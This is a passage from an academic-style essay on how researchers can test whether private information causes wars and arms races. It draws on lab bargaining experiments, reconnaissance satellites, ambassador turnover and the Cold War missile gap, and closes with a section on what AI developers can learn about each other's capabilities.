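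Testing mutual optimism requires both governments' estimates, so even complete American records would not be enough, and few of America's Cold War rivals have opened their archives as widely as the United States has. As DeWees (2018) noted in *The Psychology of Perceiving Uncertainty*, Saddam Hussein and George W. Bush were each certain of their own reading of the situation in early 2003. A study of American documents alone would describe only Bush's beliefs. Some research does cover other countries, including a dissertation by Stepak that examines Israeli decisions about Iran, Lebanon and Syria. Friedman's survey covered many nationalities, but he cautioned that its results might not apply to countries such as China.

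Officials may also write estimates to win an argument at home. An air force that wants more bombers has a reason to describe the enemy's air defenses as strong, and critics have raised similar suspicions about the American estimates behind the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. Schub's finding that diplomats and defense officials recommended similar policies offers little reassurance, because he studied crises, and budgets matter more in long-term planning. Comparing estimates from agencies with different interests can help researchers detect this bias. If the air force and the army disagree, and each one's estimate serves its own interests, the researcher has reason to doubt that either reported its honest belief.

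Finally, leaders may not believe the estimates they receive, or even read them. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and relied on their intuition that American forces could easily stabilize the country. Minutes of private meetings are better evidence of what leaders thought. In June 1964, for example, President Johnson told his advisers to go ahead with a mission in Laos but admitted he had doubts about it. The minutes don't show whether he would have acted differently if he had been sure.

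## Separating private information from other causes

To show that private information was a cause of a war, a researcher needs similar cases that differ in what the two sides knew, and such cases are rare. It would not be enough to read everything the two governments wrote about each other before the war and find that each had badly misjudged the other's army, because the war might have happened even if neither had kept any secrets.

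### How other causes get mixed in

Commitment problems often occur in the same cases as private information. Russian leaders underestimated Japan in 1904, but Russia was also finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it send many more troops to Manchuria, and it could not credibly promise not to use that advantage. Japan therefore would have had a reason to fight even if Russian leaders had judged its strength correctly. A researcher with a good measure of Japan's secrets would count this war as evidence that private information causes conflict. Controlling for changes in the capability index would not fully solve this problem, because the index leaves out railways.

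Hostility can produce both ignorance and war. In January 1961 the United States broke off relations with Cuba and closed its embassy in Havana, and in April it sent Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs. A researcher who used embassy closures as a proxy for lost information would see that loss followed by an attack. But President Eisenhower had approved a plan to train exiles in March 1960, ten months before the embassy closed.

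This kind of confounding can be large. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, collected data on American ambassadors from 1960 onwards. Countries began a militarized dispute with the United States in 0.97 percent of the years when they had the same American ambassador throughout, and in 3.31 percent of the years when the post was vacant for any period. When Malis dropped the cases without normal diplomatic relations, the second figure fell to 1.90 percent and the first stayed the same. Those cases had therefore accounted for about 60 percent of the original gap.

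Selection is a problem because the disputes that become visible are unusual. In May 1994, talks between the United States and Canada over Pacific salmon stalled while American boats kept fishing. Canada threatened to obstruct the sea route between Washington state and Alaska. The American ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to limit the catch, and the talks continued. In May 1997, after talks broke down again, the Canadian coast guard seized American fishing boats. Only the 1997 quarrel became a militarized dispute, so a researcher who studied only militarized disputes would miss the 1994 one, which was similar but ended quietly.

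Suppose that 1,000 disagreements involve private information and another 1,000 do not. Of those with private information, 200 become crises and 20 of the crises become wars. Of those without it, 50 become crises and 5 become wars. A study of crises alone would find that private information has no effect, because 10 percent of crises become wars in both groups, even though private information makes a disagreement four times as likely to end in war.

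Governments also adjust to anything that obviously changes their chances of winning. Early and Gartzke (2021) suggest in *Spying from Space* that this is one reason researchers have found so little connection between new military technology and war. If everyone can see that a weapon favours one side, the other side will usually concede something, so the weapon will change the terms of the settlement rather than the number of wars.

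### Quek's laboratory experiment

An experimenter can avoid these problems by assigning private information at random. Participants who receive it are then, on average, no more hostile to begin with than those who don't. The experimenter can also record how every pair bargains, including pairs that settle immediately.

Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) separates private information from commitment problems using a 2-by-2 design. Participants bargained for money with or without private information, and with or without a commitment problem. Comparing the groups shows the effect of each cause when the other is held fixed, which is nearly impossible to do with historical data. Commitment problems sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference.

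The theory can predict a result very similar to the one found for private information, so that result is weaker evidence against private information as a cause than it may seem. In the earlier example of a declining state, A and B had 200 dollars to divide over two years. B attacked because fighting was worth 140 dollars to it and A could credibly offer only the first year's 100.

Now suppose there is a three in four chance that war would cost B 40 instead of 20, and only B knows which. Fighting is worth either 120 or 140 to B. Both are more than 100, so B attacks whatever its secret is. If A could bind itself to pay B next year as well, the secret would matter. A could promise 140 over the two years, which B would always accept, and keep 60. Or it could promise 120 and keep 80, with a one in four chance of a war worth only 20 to A. The gamble is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 on average,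 so A takes it. The predicted risks of war are:

| | Both sides know B's cost | Only B knows its cost |
|---|---|---|
| A can bind itself | 0% | 25% |
| A cannot bind itself | 100% | 100% |

Private information raises the risk of war by 25 points in the top row and by nothing in the bottom row, where war was already certain. A real commitment problem will be less extreme than this one, and people in a laboratory do not always behave as the theory predicts. If some pairs kept the peace despite the shift in power, private information could still have caused additional conflict among them, so finding that it made no difference is informative. But that finding does not show what private information does between rivals whose relative strength is stable.

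The lack of a significant difference is also easy to overinterpret. In an experiment with 50 pairs in each condition and a conflict rate of about one half, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points. The experiment would easily detect a commitment problem that raised conflict by 50 points, but it would usually miss a 10-point effect of private information, even though an effect of that size would be large for real wars.

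Quek's experiment therefore supports the claim that commitment problems can cause conflict on their own, and it is a reason not to assume that private information matters in every dispute where it exists. It is much weaker evidence about how often either one causes wars. The students played for small sums and had no public to answer to, and the experimenter told them the rules and the possible costs. A government has to guess what its rival might be hiding, and it may be far too sure of its guess, as Schub found in some American crises. It can also spy on the rival or delay a decision for months. Some of these differences could make private information more dangerous for governments than for students, and others could make it less so.

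### Other bargaining experiments

Quek's result would be more convincing if other experiments agreed with it, but most of them have varied something else. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) comes closest to the theory's account of hidden capability. Two participants, who each knew only their own strength, negotiated over how to share a resource. If they failed to agree, their payoffs depended on their strengths. In one treatment they sent each other messages about their strength before making demands. In the other they sent the messages to a mediator, who then recommended a settlement.

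The mediator had no money to offer, no power to enforce anything and less information than either participant. In theory it can still make peace more likely, because it does not have to pass on exactly what it hears. A weak participant who admits weakness directly to an opponent invites a larger demand. Admitting it to the mediator is less risky if the mediator's recommendation only partly reflects the admission. The experiment tests whether the way people communicate changes the effect of private information. Every participant had private information, so the experiment cannot show how much conflict that information caused, and it neither confirms nor contradicts Quek.

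*Parity Promotes Peace* reports an experiment in which paired participants were either close in strength or very unequal. In some cases, they could settle their conflict by committing to accept the result of a random device, such as a coin toss. The prediction was that near-equals would use the device, while a much stronger participant would refuse it. For example, if two sides fight over a prize worth 100 and fighting costs each of them 20, equals can each expect 30 from fighting and 50 from a fair coin toss. A participant with an 80 percent chance of winning can expect 60 from fighting, and so has no reason to accept the coin toss. Behaviour in the experiment was largely consistent with the predictions.

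In this experiment, parity made peace easier because participants could commit themselves, and the design did not depend on changing what they knew. This is further evidence that parity is a poor proxy for private information. It also fits Quek's finding that being able to make a binding agreement matters a lot.

Language models can now replace the participants. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a repeated security dilemma, a game in which one player's attempt to make itself safer can threaten the others. The researchers varied the number of players, whether the game had a known end, and whether players could communicate. Communication reduced war by 22.5 percentage points. The researchers also recorded each model's private reasoning and public messages so they could compare the two and look for the reasons for an attack.

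An experimenter normally has to infer human participants' beliefs from their choices or ask about them. When the players are models, the experimenter can also read their written reasoning. If the game randomly assigned private information about strength, that reasoning could show whether a player that attacked had underestimated its opponent or knowingly taken a risk. However, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice. Models have also probably been trained on many accounts of wars and of bargaining theory, so if they behave as Fearon predicted, they may be repeating an argument they have learned. The paper on the experiment presents the method as a complement to other research on conflict.

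### Reconnaissance satellites

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for changes in what governments can see, and reconnaissance satellites brought one of the largest. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War.

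Early and Gartzke tested whether reconnaissance satellites made serious conflict less likely by comparing pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. The outcome they measured was militarized disputes with high casualties, which are closer to what bargaining theorists mean by war than a threat or a border incident is. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they said the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

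Interpreting this as the effect of satellites requires assuming that, after accounting for the factors in the analysis, states with satellites would have been as likely to fight as other states if they had not had them. This is a strong assumption, since the states that could afford satellites were unusual in many other ways. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, a study of satellite imagery in war, reports that only two countries had spy satellites for most of the Cold War. For much of the period, the United States and the Soviet Union were therefore the only pair in which both sides had satellites. They also had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, so their case gives a statistical model little information for separating the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons.

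Even if satellites made peace more likely, they may not have done so by revealing private information about strength. Early and Gartzke's main argument is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. Fearon treated the advantage of attacking first as a source of commitment problems, because neither side can commit to not using it. Suppose that two sides know each other's strength exactly, that a surprise attack gives either one a 75 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that war costs each side 20. Attacking first is then worth 55 to each side, and no division of 100 can give both that much. If satellites reduce the attacker's chance to 60 percent, attacking first is worth only 40, and an even split is enough to keep the peace.

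Satellites also help a state fight, because a picture that shows how many missiles a rival has may also show where to aim. According to the Space Policy Institute (2024), the historian Aaron Bateman used recently declassified documents to study how reconnaissance technology helped make American conventional and nuclear targeting more flexible in the late Cold War. Burdette (2025) examined how much the American missions needed to defend Taiwan depend on satellites and how well those satellites could survive a Chinese attack. Gartzke and Early noted that imagery helps Ukrainian forces take the initiative as well as prepare their defences.

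By improving targeting, a satellite changes the balance of power as well as what each side knows about it. Suppose it raises its owner's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 percent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 20 percent of what is in dispute by fighting. The settlements that both sides prefer to war then shift from those giving the owner 30 to 70 percent to those giving it 40 to 80 percent. An owner that already holds 35 percent now has reason to threaten war, while a rival that holds 25 percent no longer has reason to fight. Better targeting could therefore cause disputes or prevent them, depending on the existing division, and neither effect would come from private information.

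Early and Gartzke argue that satellites are a public form of espionage. A spy who finds a gap in a rival's defences has to keep it secret, because the rival would close the gap if it found out, and this makes attacking more tempting than bargaining. Everyone knows that a satellite is overhead, but hiding from it is difficult, so its owner can use the advantage in negotiations without losing it. This plausibly explains why satellites would be less dangerous than other intelligence, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing more about a rival from the effect of gaining a military advantage.

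Differences between satellites could help separate the effect of reducing private information from that of better targeting. The first American satellites returned their film to earth in capsules, so the pictures arrived in time to count missile sites but too late to direct fire at moving troops. If disputes had already declined during this period, better targeting would be a less likely explanation. Another option is to study commercial imagery, which gives information to states that cannot build satellites. In an article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke reported evidence from a limited test that commercial imagery also reduces the risk of aggression. But access to it depends on politics. France sold satellite images to Iraq before the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 but refused to afterwards, which is another case of hostility causing a loss of information.

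In the same article, written shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Early and Gartzke thought that losing the element of surprise might make Russia hesitate, because everyone could see its build-up. They also said that satellites could not explain why the troops were there. One invasion does not refute a statistical result, but in this case satellite pictures left Russia's resolve uncertain and could not show how well its army would perform.

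### Gaps between ambassadors

Embassies are another source of information. Governments sometimes withdraw an ambassador because relations are bad, so comparing years with and without one is misleading. But American ambassadors usually serve about three years, and this timetable creates something close to an experiment. If an ambassador arrived in 2000, the post will probably change hands in 2003, whatever is happening between the two countries by then.

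Malis therefore used the instrumental variables method, with an arrival three years earlier as the predictor of turnover. An arrival raised the chance of turnover three years later by about 25 percentage points and the chance of a militarized dispute in that same year by a little over half a point. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimated effect of a turnover, a 2.2-point increase in the chance of a dispute. An ordinary regression, which uses all turnovers whatever their cause, gave an estimate of 0.9 points.

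Malis offered two explanations for the difference. Governments may fill a post quickly when a conflict seems likely, which would make vacancies look safer than they are. Alternatively, an ambassador may matter most in the countries that follow the timetable most closely.

An increase of 2.2 percentage points is large when the usual risk is about 1 percent a year, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 1.1 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 4.4. The sample has 6,279 country-years, and disputes began in only 86 of them.

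The method assumes that an arrival is unrelated to anything else that would cause a dispute three years later, and that it affects disputes in that year only through turnover. Malis checked this by looking at the years on either side. If appointments reflected some longer-term tension, an arrival should also predict disputes two or four years later, but it predicted them only in the third year. The assumption seems much safer than the one needed for satellites, because no government built its satellites on a fixed timetable that ignored its rivals.

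The effect is less clearly related to private information. Malis attributed it to a commitment problem. Ambassadors usually want good relations with their host country more than other American officials do, but an acting official or a newcomer has less influence in Washington, so the host government has less reason to rely on their promises.

Several of Malis's findings support this explanation. Turnover also reduced American exports to the host country by about 10 percent, which hidden military strength cannot explain. Nearly all the other embassy staff stay when the ambassador leaves, and the host country usually has its own embassy in Washington, which keeps much of the information flowing. The result for disputes also held when Malis accounted for the host country's representation in the United States.

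Even so, one case shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The American ambassador to Egypt left in June 1964, and his successor, Lucius Battle, arrived in late September. An agreement on American food aid was about to expire. In November Battle urged Washington to show soon that cooperation would continue, but he had not yet had a substantive meeting with President Nasser. In December the Egyptian air force shot down an American oil company's plane, and a few days later Nasser denounced American pressure in a speech. Malis argued that Nasser escalated because he needed results faster than Battle could deliver them, which is a problem of influence. But Malis also thought that Nasser might not have known about Battle's efforts, which would be private information about American intentions rather than military strength.

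### What each design can establish

The designs differ in how they change what the two sides know, and therefore in what a researcher can conclude.

| Design | Source of the difference | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory bargaining | The experimenter assigns secrets at random | Whether a secret causes conflict in that game | Whether governments would react in the same way |
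| Ambassador rotation | A timetable removes the ambassador | Whether turnover causes real disputes | Whether the cause is lost information or lost influence |
| Satellites | Some states acquire them | Whether their owners have fewer serious disputes | Whether satellites are the cause, and whether they work through knowledge, surprise or targeting |

Bas and Schub's study of secret alliances is closest to the satellite study in this respect. They measured private information more directly, and their checks made it less likely that planned attacks explain the results, but governments still chose which alliances to sign and which to hide.

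Laboratory results are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. If private information raised the rate of conflict in a game from 20 to 40 percent, it would not follow that it doubles the risk of war, because the experimenter chose the stakes, the costs and the range of possible secrets. The participants also start with a disagreement, while real governments can avoid raising an issue. Observational studies include governments' decisions about whether to raise an issue and the real costs of conflict, so their estimates are on the right scale, but those estimates may reflect a cause other than private information.

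Laboratory experiments and historical studies would be more useful together, because researchers could use experiments to find where private information should matter and then check whether historical conflicts follow the same pattern. Suppose an experiment found that private information about strength causes conflict when power is stable but adds little when power is shifting. If satellites prevent disputes by revealing strength, they should then have their largest effect among pairs of states whose relative power is stable. If they work mainly by improving targeting, there is no obvious reason to expect that difference.

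## Testing whether uncertainty causes arms races

A cause of war is not necessarily a cause of arms races, because rivals can have either one without the other. But arms races raise a puzzle similar to that of war. If two states both double their armies, they may end up as evenly matched as before and much poorer. They would have done better to agree beforehand not to expand, and private information is one possible reason they don't.

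### How researchers identify an arms race

A researcher has to decide how fast military spending must grow, for how long, and whether each side must be reacting to the other. Diehl (1983) required both states to raise their spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the three years before a dispute. These invented pairs of states show how much depends on the rule:

| Growth in spending over three years | Average of at least 8%? | At least 8% every year? | Arming against each other? |
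|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 11% and 9, 10, 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20, 2, 5% and 9, 10, 9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12, 10, 9% and 9, 12, 10% | Yes | Yes | No |

Britain and France both rearmed quickly in the late 1930s because of Germany, not because of each other. Spending figures cannot show whom a state is arming against. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, argues that an arms race differs from a mutual build-up mainly in the states' motives, and that research has stalled because motives are so hard to measure.

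The long debate about whether arms races lead to war shows what these choices can do. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, sets out the main results and adds a re-analysis with newer data:

| Study | Disputes | Disputes that followed an arms race | Became wars after a race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 99 | 28 | 82% | 4% |
| Diehl (1983) | 86 | 13 | 23% | 12% |
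| Sample (1997) | 257 | 53 | 26% | 8% |
| Miller (2025) | 2,324 | 95 | 21% | 8% |

Wallace never published his index of arms races, and Diehl could not reproduce it. According to Miller, the index probably also counted one-sided build-ups. Most of Wallace's supporting evidence came from the two world wars, which he split into many pairs of states. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way.

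Diehl's result is also fragile, in his case because he had only 13 arms races. The difference he found was not statistically significant, but it would have been, under the chi-squared test these studies used, if he had coded just two more of his wars as following an arms race. Sample applied Diehl's index to a larger set of disputes and did find a significant difference. According to the literature review in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Horn (1987) found that brief periods of rapid arming do not raise the risk of war.

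All four studies in the table start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that never led to one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, instead identified races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 regardless of whether a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and war more likely. Studying what causes arms races also requires such a list, because a researcher who only knows about races that ended in disputes may mistake a cause of disputes for a cause of races.

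### Rider's test

Toby Rider used the bargaining approach in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), one of the first systematic statistical tests of what causes arms races. He argued that states race because they are uncertain about each other and arming reveals information. In his view, feeling threatened cannot fully explain arms races, since threatened states should still prefer a settlement to an expensive competition.

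Suppose B will get 45 in a settlement if A thinks B is strong and 25 if A thinks B is weak. A military build-up would cost B 12 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak, because a weak B has to borrow the money. Being thought strong is worth 20 to B, so B will arm only if it is strong, and A can learn B's strength by seeing whether it arms. A strong B still wastes the 12, because it would have got the same settlement without arming if A had known its strength from the start.

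Rider expected arms races to be most likely when the stakes were high and the states were very uncertain about each other, for example in rivalries over territory and early in a new leader's tenure. The results matched his expectations.

This is evidence that uncertainty contributes to arms races, but it is little evidence about the role of hidden capability, since a change of leader mainly creates uncertainty about resolve. New leaders may also arm because they promised voters they would. Territory mainly measures the stakes, and a state might arm more to win a valuable province even if it knew everything about its rival. A more demanding test would check whether a change of leader raises the risk of a race more in territorial rivalries than in others. If the increase were the same in both, new leaders' spending plans could explain it as well as uncertainty could.

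Secrecy can also hide the arms races that researchers are trying to count. Suppose that 20 of 100 highly secretive pairs of states have arms races, compared with 10 of 100 more open pairs. If the secretive states keep half of their races out of the published spending figures, a researcher will count 10 races in each group and conclude that secrecy has no effect.

### How arming creates private information

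In Rider's account, uncertainty comes first and arming reduces it. Meirowitz and Sartori showed that arming can also create uncertainty. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in their armed forces and then bargain. Across a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war.

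A simplified example, in which only B arms, shows why. The prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. B has a 40 percent chance of winning a war but can raise it to 60 percent by secretly spending 8 on weapons. War is therefore worth 30 to B without the weapons and 50 with them, before subtracting the 8 spent on them. A makes an offer without knowing whether B has armed.

- If A is sure that B has not armed, it will offer 30. B would do better to arm and fight, which leaves it with 50 − 8 = 42.
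- If A is sure that B has armed, it will offer 50. B would do better to save the 8 and take the 50 anyway.

Neither choice works for B if A can predict it, so B has to be unpredictable. In the solution, B arms half the time, and A offers 50 in 60 percent of cases and 30 in the rest. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour. War happens when B has armed and A offers 30, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, even though neither side had private information at the start.

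If A could see B's weapons, it would offer 50 to an armed B and 30 to an unarmed one. B would then always arm, twice as often as under secrecy, because arming would leave it with 42 instead of 30. There would never be a war. A researcher comparing open and secretive states could therefore find fewer build-ups among the secretive ones, even though secrecy was making war more likely.

If states arm to reveal information, uncertainty should be high before a build-up and fall during it, whereas if arming creates the secrets, uncertainty should rise. A study that measures uncertainty and arming in the same year cannot distinguish the two theories, because either process could produce a correlation.

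Measuring uncertainty a few years before the race helps, but it may not rule out the possibility that arming caused the uncertainty. Germany secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s and did not openly announce an air force until 1935. If a researcher dated the build-up from the announcement, the secrecy would seem to come before the arming that caused it.

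### Hidden arming and preventive attack

Private information about arming may also prevent an arms race by leading a rival to attack first. Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns*, study a state that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

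Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is not arming. A small calculation helps explain this. Suppose the rival would lose 40 if the state secretly acquired a weapon and 10 from fighting a preventive war, which always stops the program. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the state is arming is above 10/40, or 25 percent. If the rival's estimate of that chance stayed above 25 percent, it would always attack and arming would be pointless, but if the estimate stayed below, it would never attack and arming would be safe. The state will therefore arm about a quarter of the time, and three quarters of the attacks will hit a state that had no program. If the rival would lose 20 from a war instead, the threshold would be 50 percent and half of the attacks would be mistaken.

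Their main case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programs. Iraq and the United States were not in an arms race, so a study limited to arms races would omit this case and could underestimate the effects of uncertainty about arming.

The model also makes it harder to separate private information from commitment problems. Debs and Monteiro accept that a rising state cannot credibly promise to stay moderate, but argue that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investment, which rivals can deter if they can see it. In such cases, war requires both hidden information and a commitment problem.

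*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models when a state attacks a rival's nuclear program. One state works on nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its progress. Without a deal to stop the program, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. If a finished bomb would lower the observer's payoff by 40, the expected loss from waiting another year is 2 when the chance of completion that year is 5 percent, and 24 when it is 60 percent. Early on it makes sense to wait, because the program may stall. But the observer can misjudge progress, so it may attack a program that was years from success or be surprised by a bomb it thought was far away.

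According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' review, Bas and Coe found that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a program does. This helps with measurement because the estimate reflects what the observer believed. Intelligence agencies often write down how many years they think a program needs, so a researcher can track how the belief changes within a pair of states. The estimates should predate the crisis, because a government that has already decided to attack has a reason to say that time is running out.

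### When a state can simply show its strength

A strong state can sometimes prove its strength, which would make much of this secrecy unnecessary. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) begins with an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Union garrison under John Wilder held the town of Munfordville, Kentucky. It had already beaten off one attack and refused several demands to surrender when a Confederate army of about 24,000 arrived. Wilder had no reason to believe the latest claim of overwhelming force, so he asked to see the army. A Confederate general took him along the lines, and after counting the guns Wilder surrendered without another battle.

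In another of Lindsey's examples, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's still secret alliance treaty with Austria-Hungary in 1887. If proof is this easy, hidden strength should cause little trouble, because strong states would prove their strength and their rivals would assume that any state that refused was weak. Lindsey notes that even the states in Meirowitz and Sartori's model stay at peace if they can perfectly reveal their capabilities.

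He argues that states still keep secrets because an opponent can use the information. Wilder could do nothing about an army that had already surrounded him. In 1944, however, the Allies had secretly built mobile harbours that let them land in Normandy without capturing a port. If they had shown the harbours to the Germans to prove their strength, the Germans would have moved troops to Normandy.

Suppose that B has a plan that gives it a 70 percent chance of victory if A doesn't know about it and 50 percent if A does. The prize is again 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If B reveals the plan, war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side. They save 20 by not fighting, and if they split that evenly, B gets 50. If B hides the plan and fights, it expects 70 − 10 = 60, so it prefers to do that. A could keep the peace by offering 60, but it won't want to offer that much if it thinks B probably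 has no such plan. If surprise raised B's chances only to 55 percent, fighting would be worth 45 and B would reveal the plan.

In Lindsey's model, weak states may also hide their weakness and fight, because an opponent who overestimates them may defend the wrong place. So a state's refusal to show its strength is hard to interpret. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and the Soviet leaders refused. They may have been hiding weakness, but a strong Soviet Union would also have had reason to refuse, since the photographs would have helped American bombers find their targets.

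### The missile gap

The refusal left American analysts with little information when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In August 1958, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within two or three years of deploying its first ten, which they expected in 1959. The fear that the United States was falling far behind became known as the missile gap.

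In November 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. The claim was false, and on its own it should have persuaded nobody, because even a weak Soviet Union had good reason to make it. Sputnik made the claim more believable by showing that Soviet rockets worked, though it could not show how many there were.

The declassified National Intelligence Estimates show how the American view of Soviet strength in 1961 changed:

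| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

The last and largest correction followed new photographs from reconnaissance satellites. Accounts of the missile gap often put the totals at that point at about 40 ICBMs for the United States and 4 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure matches later evidence of four operational launchers at Plesetsk in northern Russia, but American analysts' lowest estimate in September 1961 was 10. The American figure depends on the date, because the total was rising every month, and on which missiles count as ready. The comparison also leaves out bombers and submarines, in which the United States had a large lead.

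Every range in the table was too high, so the analysts were overconfident as well as wrong. Their disagreements in August 1960 matched their employers' interests. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest figure, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high.

### Why both sides kept building

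By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Error, uncertainty and domestic politics could each explain this buildup, and each should have left different evidence.

If the overestimates caused the build-up, American plans should have shrunk once analysts corrected the estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked for more missile submarines and more capacity to build ICBMs. Mistaken estimates could explain the political pressure behind those requests. But his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap, and most of the missiles entered service long after the September estimate. Overestimates of the existing Soviet force are therefore a poor explanation for the final size of the American one.

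Uncertainty about future Soviet forces fits the timing better. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a massive build-up, but could not be certain that it wouldn't attempt one. He added that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is direct testimony from the official responsible, although he gave it six years later and had a reason to make the decision look prudent. It is also more about Soviet intentions, which satellites could not photograph, than about existing strength.

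Domestic politics may also have influenced the number of US missiles. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House advisers told Kennedy that far fewer missiles would be enough. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress. If this account is accurate, better intelligence might have changed the final number very little.

The planning papers from 1961 to 1964 could help separate these explanations. A government insuring itself against uncertainty should plan for the top of the estimated range, and should cut its plans when the range narrows, even if the best guess stays the same. If politics determined how much it planned to build, its requests should follow the positions of Congress and the Air Force and barely react to new estimates. Researchers would also need to ask whether a government concerned only with security would have built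 as much, because a politically convenient build-up might still have been the best choice available. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser similarly asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to protect itself.

The Soviet side of the race needs a separate explanation. In October 1961 the American deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the American lead, and Soviet officials could follow the size of the American force in newspapers and congressional testimony. The Soviet Union still built enough ICBMs to overtake the United States by about 1970. Soviet leaders knew roughly how many missiles the Americans had, though they may have been unsure what the Americans would do with their lead. Researchers who code the whole competition as a single arms race, with one measure of uncertainty for the pair, would miss this difference between the two sides.

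## Measuring what AI developers know about each other

AI companies, like states, compete without knowing exactly how strong their rivals are. Leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Measuring what these companies hide from each other would involve many of the same difficulties as measuring what states hide.

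Strength is easier to test among AI developers than among states, however. Anyone can pay to use a rival's released model, whereas Russia could not test Japan's army before fighting it in 1904. Researchers can give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, instead of relying on a measure of size such as CINC. Hidden strength may also become known sooner, since a company may release a secret model a few months after finishing it, while historians sometimes waited decades to read a secret treaty. Researchers will still miss any model that a company never releases or mentions.

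Developers' beliefs about each other are harder to study. Governments declassify some of their old intelligence reports, but companies have no similar practice, and executives who talk about rivals in public may be trying to impress investors. Close scores don't reveal these beliefs, because two developers with equal scores might know everything about each other or almost nothing. Parity of power is a doubtful proxy for the same reason.

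### What rivals can and cannot see

Rivals cannot see a company's unreleased models, most details of how it trains them, or how fast its internal research is going. They have to work these out from things they can see:

| Visible indicator | What rivals can learn from it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | What a customer can get the model to do | Newer models, and abilities that safeguards block |
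| Benchmark scores | How models compare on fixed tasks | Results that the company chose not to publish |
| Prices | What customers pay | What it costs to run the model |
| Data centres | How much computing power is at a site | How much of it goes to research, and what the company rents elsewhere |
| Staff who change employer | The methods they worked with | Anything the company developed after they left |

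Prices, like other indicators of a rival's capabilities, can be ambiguous. In November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the word fragments a model reads. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company expected to list its shares later that month. A rival could not tell from the price alone whether Anthropic had found a cheaper way to run the model or was giving up profit to win customers.

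Data centres are easy to count but may not belong to the companies that use them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how Chinese developers have rented computing power elsewhere in Asia, which the United States has since made harder. Counting only the data centres in China would have understated the computing power these developers could use.

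Rivals can also learn something about training methods from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's output. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. American companies have responded by strengthening their defences and hiding their models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Rivals may therefore learn less from a released model than they would have a year earlier, and researchers comparing the two years would have to allow for that.

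### Why public scores cannot show who is ahead

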